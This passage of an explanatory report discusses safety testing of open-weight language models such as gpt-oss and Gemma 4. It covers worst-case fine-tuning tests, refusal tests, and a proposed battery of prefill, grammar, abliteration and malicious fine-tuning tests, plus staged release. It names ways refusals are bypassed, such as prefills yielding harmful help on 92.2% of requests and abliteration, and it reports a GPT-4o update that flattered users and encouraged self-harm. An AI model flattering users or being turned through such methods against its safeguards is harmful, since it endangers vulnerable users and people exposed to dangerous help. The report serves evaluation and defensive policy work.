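In an unusually demanding test of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

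The tests of refusal were much weaker. OpenAI's model card reports that about 98% to 99% of gpt-oss-120b's replies were safe when requests contained known jailbreak text, but its jailbreak section includes no tests with prefills or grammars. FAR.AI later got harmful help on 92.2% of its requests with one type of prefill. The requests were different, but the contrast suggests that good results on jailbreak prompts are weak evidence of how a model will respond to prefills.

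Fine-tuning tests show whether a model is dangerous after someone has removed its refusals and trained it to do harm. If it isn't, a prefill on a local copy adds little risk. A company that plans to host the model also needs to know how well the original refuses when customers use format controls such as prefills, which fine-tuning tests don't measure. A developer could cover both cases with five tests on the same harmful requests.

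| Test | What the developer would learn |
|---|---|
| Direct requests | How often the model refuses in normal use |
| Prefills in the reasoning and the answer | The risk on hosts that accept prefills |
| A code grammar, and a schema with fixed text | The risk on hosts that accept these controls |
| An abliterated copy | How much help a local attacker gets with little effort |
| A maliciously fine-tuned copy | How much help a skilled, well-funded attacker gets |

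The first four are cheap, since common software already supports the format controls and abliteration takes one command.

Other developers' public accounts are often vague. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the company filtered the training data to reduce unsafe output and gave Gemma 4 the same safety evaluations as its Gemini models. Gemini's weights are not public, so tests designed for it would not need to cover tampering. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered, which makes methods hard to compare. United States regulation does little to make up for these omissions; 商傳媒 reports that the voluntary safety checks the government introduced in August 2026 do not cover open-source models.

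### Withholding or delaying the weights

Publishing weights is irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Keeping weights private also makes these attacks harder to study. Much of the evidence on why format controls weaken refusal comes from researchers who could examine a model's activations or retrain it, which they can't do through an ordinary API. And withholding one model achieves little if a similar one is already public. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss after finding that existing open-weight models scored about as well on most of its biology tests. But if every developer compares a new model only with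 the last one released, a series of small increases in capability can add up to a large one.

A staged release reduces this trade-off. The developer first offers the model through its own API, gives selected testers access to prefills, forced tool calls and grammars, and retrains the model if they find serious weaknesses. The developer can run the fine-tuning tests itself during the same period. If a fine-tuned copy is dangerous, the developer should keep the weights private, because better refusals would not protect the copies that other people run.
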